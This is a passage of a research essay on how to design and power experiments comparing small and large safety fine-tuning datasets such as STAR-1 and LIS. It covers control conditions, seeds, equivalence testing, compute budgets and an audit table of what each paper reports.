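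SafeTuneBed compares defences rather than safety datasets, and all its demonstrations start from a Llama 2 chat model, which is old and already has its developer's safety training. It counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and GPT-4o-mini scores how harmful the answers are. It lists no test for over-refusal. The toolkit accepts new datasets and tests, so other researchers could fill these gaps.

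### An experiment for the strongest claim

Suppose a team claims that its 1,000-example recipe makes models safer than a rival dataset of 100,000 examples does. Researchers should test this on at least three starting models: a base model that they have trained only on general instructions, a current instruct model and a reasoning model. The base model matters most, because it has no earlier safety training for a small dataset to reactivate. Olmo 3 would be a good choice because its training data is public.

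The researchers also need comparisons that separate the effects of size, source, composition and selection.

| Training set | Compared with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe's 1,000 examples | The rival's 100,000 | The headline claim |
| The recipe's 1,000 examples | 1,000 random examples from the recipe's own pool, in the same mix | Selection |
| 1,000 random examples from the recipe's pool | 1,000 random examples from the rival, in the same mix | Source |
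| 1,000 random examples from the rival, all harmful requests | 1,000 random examples from the rival, half of them harmless | Composition |
| 1,000 random examples from the rival | 100,000 from the rival, in the same mix | Size |
| The recipe's 1,000 examples | Everything in the recipe's own pool | Whether filtering beats keeping all the data |

Crossing two sources, two mixes and two sizes, with both curated and random selection at the smaller size, gives 12 training sets (own calculation). If either pool has fewer than 100,000 examples, as STAR-1's does, the larger size should be the largest number of examples that both pools can supply.

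Two papers have already used parts of this design. *TRIDENT* (2025), which introduced the datasets of that name, cut every dataset it compared to 3,000 examples to remove the effect of size. Several contained only prompts, so it generated the missing answers with its own method, which also reduced differences between the datasets' writers. *Qwen-Scope* varied the size of one dataset and, at a single size, compared targeted with untargeted examples. It also had a different model write the targeted prompts and answers and got very similar results, so the choice of writer probably mattered little in that experiment.

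Researchers should give each training set the same tuning effort, for example by trying 12 combinations of learning rate and training length and scoring them on prompts unrelated to either dataset. They should report results both for equal passes through the data and for equal numbers of weight updates. With 32 examples per update, two passes take about 63 updates for 1,000 examples and 6,250 for 100,000. If both models stop at 63 updates, the large-data model has seen only 2% of its examples, and if both stop at 6,250, the small-data model has gone through its examples 200 times (own calculations). Each training set needs at least five seeds, and the random samples should be redrawn for each seed.

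The researchers should choose the benchmarks before training and publish the list. No benchmark should share a source with either dataset or with the tuning prompts. At least two judges, unrelated to the models that wrote the training data, should label the answers. People should check the judges' labels for every model without knowing which model wrote each answer. A safe model rarely gives unsafe answers, so they could label every answer on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to match the full set.

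Researchers should also test the same models for over-refusal and on mathematics, science and coding. Attackers should adapt their requests to each model and have the same number of attempts on each. The researchers should then fine-tune every model on ordinary instructions without safety data and repeat the safety tests.

Before any of this, the team should state which result would refute its claim. For example, it could say that the claim fails if the best-tuned large-data model has an unsafe rate as low as the small-data model's or lower, or if the small-data model's over-refusal rate is more than 2 points higher. It could add that curation has failed if 1,000 random examples from its own pool do as well. Otherwise, the team could easily switch to a combined score after seeing that the unsafe rate doesn't support the claim.

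### How many prompts and seeds?

The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect. For two models with unsafe rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, tested on separate prompts, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 10% unsafe rate from a 5% one takes about 430 prompts per model, and distinguishing 5% from 4% takes about 6,700 (own calculations), far more than most safety tests contain.

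If both models answer the same prompts, the number depends on how often they differ. Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two gives an unsafe answer, and $\delta$ the difference between their unsafe rates. Then

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If the two models' failures are unrelated, $d$ is 14% and the comparison still needs about 430 prompts. If they share three failures per 100 prompts, $d$ is 9% and 275 prompts are enough. If the other model also fails on every prompt where the safer model fails, 150 prompts are enough (own calculations).

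Variation between training seeds further raises the number of prompts needed. Suppose a model's unsafe rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per dataset, a test that allows for this variation would detect the 5-point difference only about 42% of the time, however many prompts it used. With five runs per dataset, about 870 unpaired prompts give 80% power, and with ten runs about 580 (own calculations). These figures are rough because averaging over several models removes some of the noise from individual answers, which lowers the number needed, but five runs give only an imprecise estimate of the variation between runs, which raises it.

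### Matching the evidence to the claim

A team may make a weaker claim than superiority, that its small dataset is cheaper and equally safe. A non-significant difference does not support this claim, because a small enough test will usually miss a real difference. The team needs to run an equivalence test, which means setting a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and then checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference in unsafe rates lies entirely inside it. If it doesn't matter whether the small dataset is safer, the team only has to show that it is not worse by more than the margin.

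Even this one-sided version takes more prompts than the earlier example. If both models have a true unsafe rate of 5% and the margin is 2 points, each model needs about 1,470 prompts in an unpaired comparison, or 620 in a paired one if 60% of each model's failures are on prompts the other also fails (own calculations). Li and colleagues could test such a claim on Qwen, where LIS and the full WildJailbreak dataset led to almost equal unsafe rates.

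To claim superiority, a team needs to show a difference that is larger than chance and large enough to matter. The rival's settings must be equally well tuned, and over-refusal must not rise enough to cancel the benefit. If the team also credits its selection method, it needs to compare the curated data with a random sample from the same pool. If it calls the result robust, it needs to test the model against adapted attacks and after further fine-tuning. A team that claims only that one particular model is safer than another can leave out most of the training runs.

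### Where should a small laboratory start?

Judging by the compute used to train LIS, a run on a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 0.4 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) with 1,000 examples and 41 with 100,000. The full design has 12 training sets, three starting models, five seeds and 12 settings to try for each set and model. It would take about 8,600 GPU-hours before any testing, and more than two thirds of that would go to trying the settings on the large datasets (own calculations, assuming models of this size and two passes through the data per run).

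From cheapest to most expensive, the requirements are roughly:

1. Choosing the benchmarks, the margin and the refuting result in advance, reporting error bars, and publishing every answer with its label. This costs almost nothing, and the published answers let other people apply their own judges.
2. Training on random samples of the same size with five seeds, and testing for over-refusal, which takes only one answer per prompt.
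3. Having people label the answers. At two minutes each, 100 answers from one model take a little over three hours (own calculation).
4. Adding starting models, training on the large dataset with five seeds, and fine-tuning the finished models further.
5. Tuning the settings for the large datasets and running adapted attacks. GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes through the model for a single prompt.

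A small laboratory should choose its tests first, then train on the curated set, a random sample from the same pool and a random sample from the large rival dataset. Five runs on each would take about 6 GPU-hours in total (own calculation). If the random sample from the same pool does as well as the curated set, the laboratory can drop its claim about curation before training on the full rival dataset.

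### Would such standards price out academic groups?

Beyer and colleagues discuss this objection themselves. Strong attacks are already expensive, larger tests would cost even more, and small tests let researchers with little money try ideas quickly. They add that image generation advanced quickly although its usual measures were flawed. A small sample can also reveal a large effect. Distinguishing a 30% unsafe rate from a 6% one, a gap about the size of STAR-1's lead on WildJailbreak, takes only 36 unpaired prompts per model (own calculation).

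This objection is partly right, because no university group should have to use 8,600 GPU-hours before it can publish an idea. But a weak comparison mostly shifts the work to other people. Beyer and colleagues point out that when every paper uses its own subset of prompts and its own set-up, the next team has to retrain and retest all the earlier methods. A big effect reduces the number of prompts needed, but it doesn't correct a biased judge or a badly tuned rival method.

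A group can also test a narrower claim that it can afford to test, such as whether 1,000 selected examples beat 1,000 random ones from the same pool. That result would be useful, and it doesn't require training on 100,000 examples. For the larger claim, one well-funded laboratory could train the large-data models with several seeds and release them for other groups to use as baselines. Adapted attacks would still be too expensive for some groups, which should say that their results don't cover such attacks.

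### Which requirements do STAR-1 and LIS meet?

The table covers the original papers by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, but not later tests by other teams. "Unknown" means that the information is not in the paper.

| Requirement | STAR-1 | LIS |
|---|---|---|
| Several starting models | Yes, five | Yes, two |
| A starting model without earlier safety training | Partly: most come directly from base models, but DeepSeek's training may have included refusals | Yes |
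| Random sample of the rival dataset, same size | Yes, on two models | Yes, for all three rivals |
| Random sample from its own pool | No, only a medium-scoring set | For the harmful half only |
| Same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the rival | Unknown | Roughly, for WildJailbreak only |
| Equal tuning effort for each dataset | Unknown | No, shared settings chosen at the size of LIS |
| Results for both equal passes and equal updates | No | No, equal passes only |
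| Several seeds | Unknown | Unknown |
| Error bars on safety scores | No | No |
| Held-out benchmarks | Partly: close matches removed, but WildJailbreak is also a source | Five of nine |
| Benchmarks and refuting result fixed in advance | Unknown | Unknown |
| Judge unrelated to the models that wrote the data | Yes | Yes |
| People check the judge on each model's answers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Over-refusal tests | One test, on two models | Yes, five tests |
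| Ability tests | Yes, five tests | Four tests, but not on the models in the main comparison |
| Attacks adapted to each model | No | No |
| Tests after further ordinary fine-tuning | No | No |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Without training anything, anyone can run over-refusal tests on the released STAR-1 models and the matching instruct models, and have people check the judge's labels. For LIS, the most useful addition would be the missing baseline, a plain mixture of two public datasets. Running it with five seeds would take about 5 GPU-hours (own calculation).
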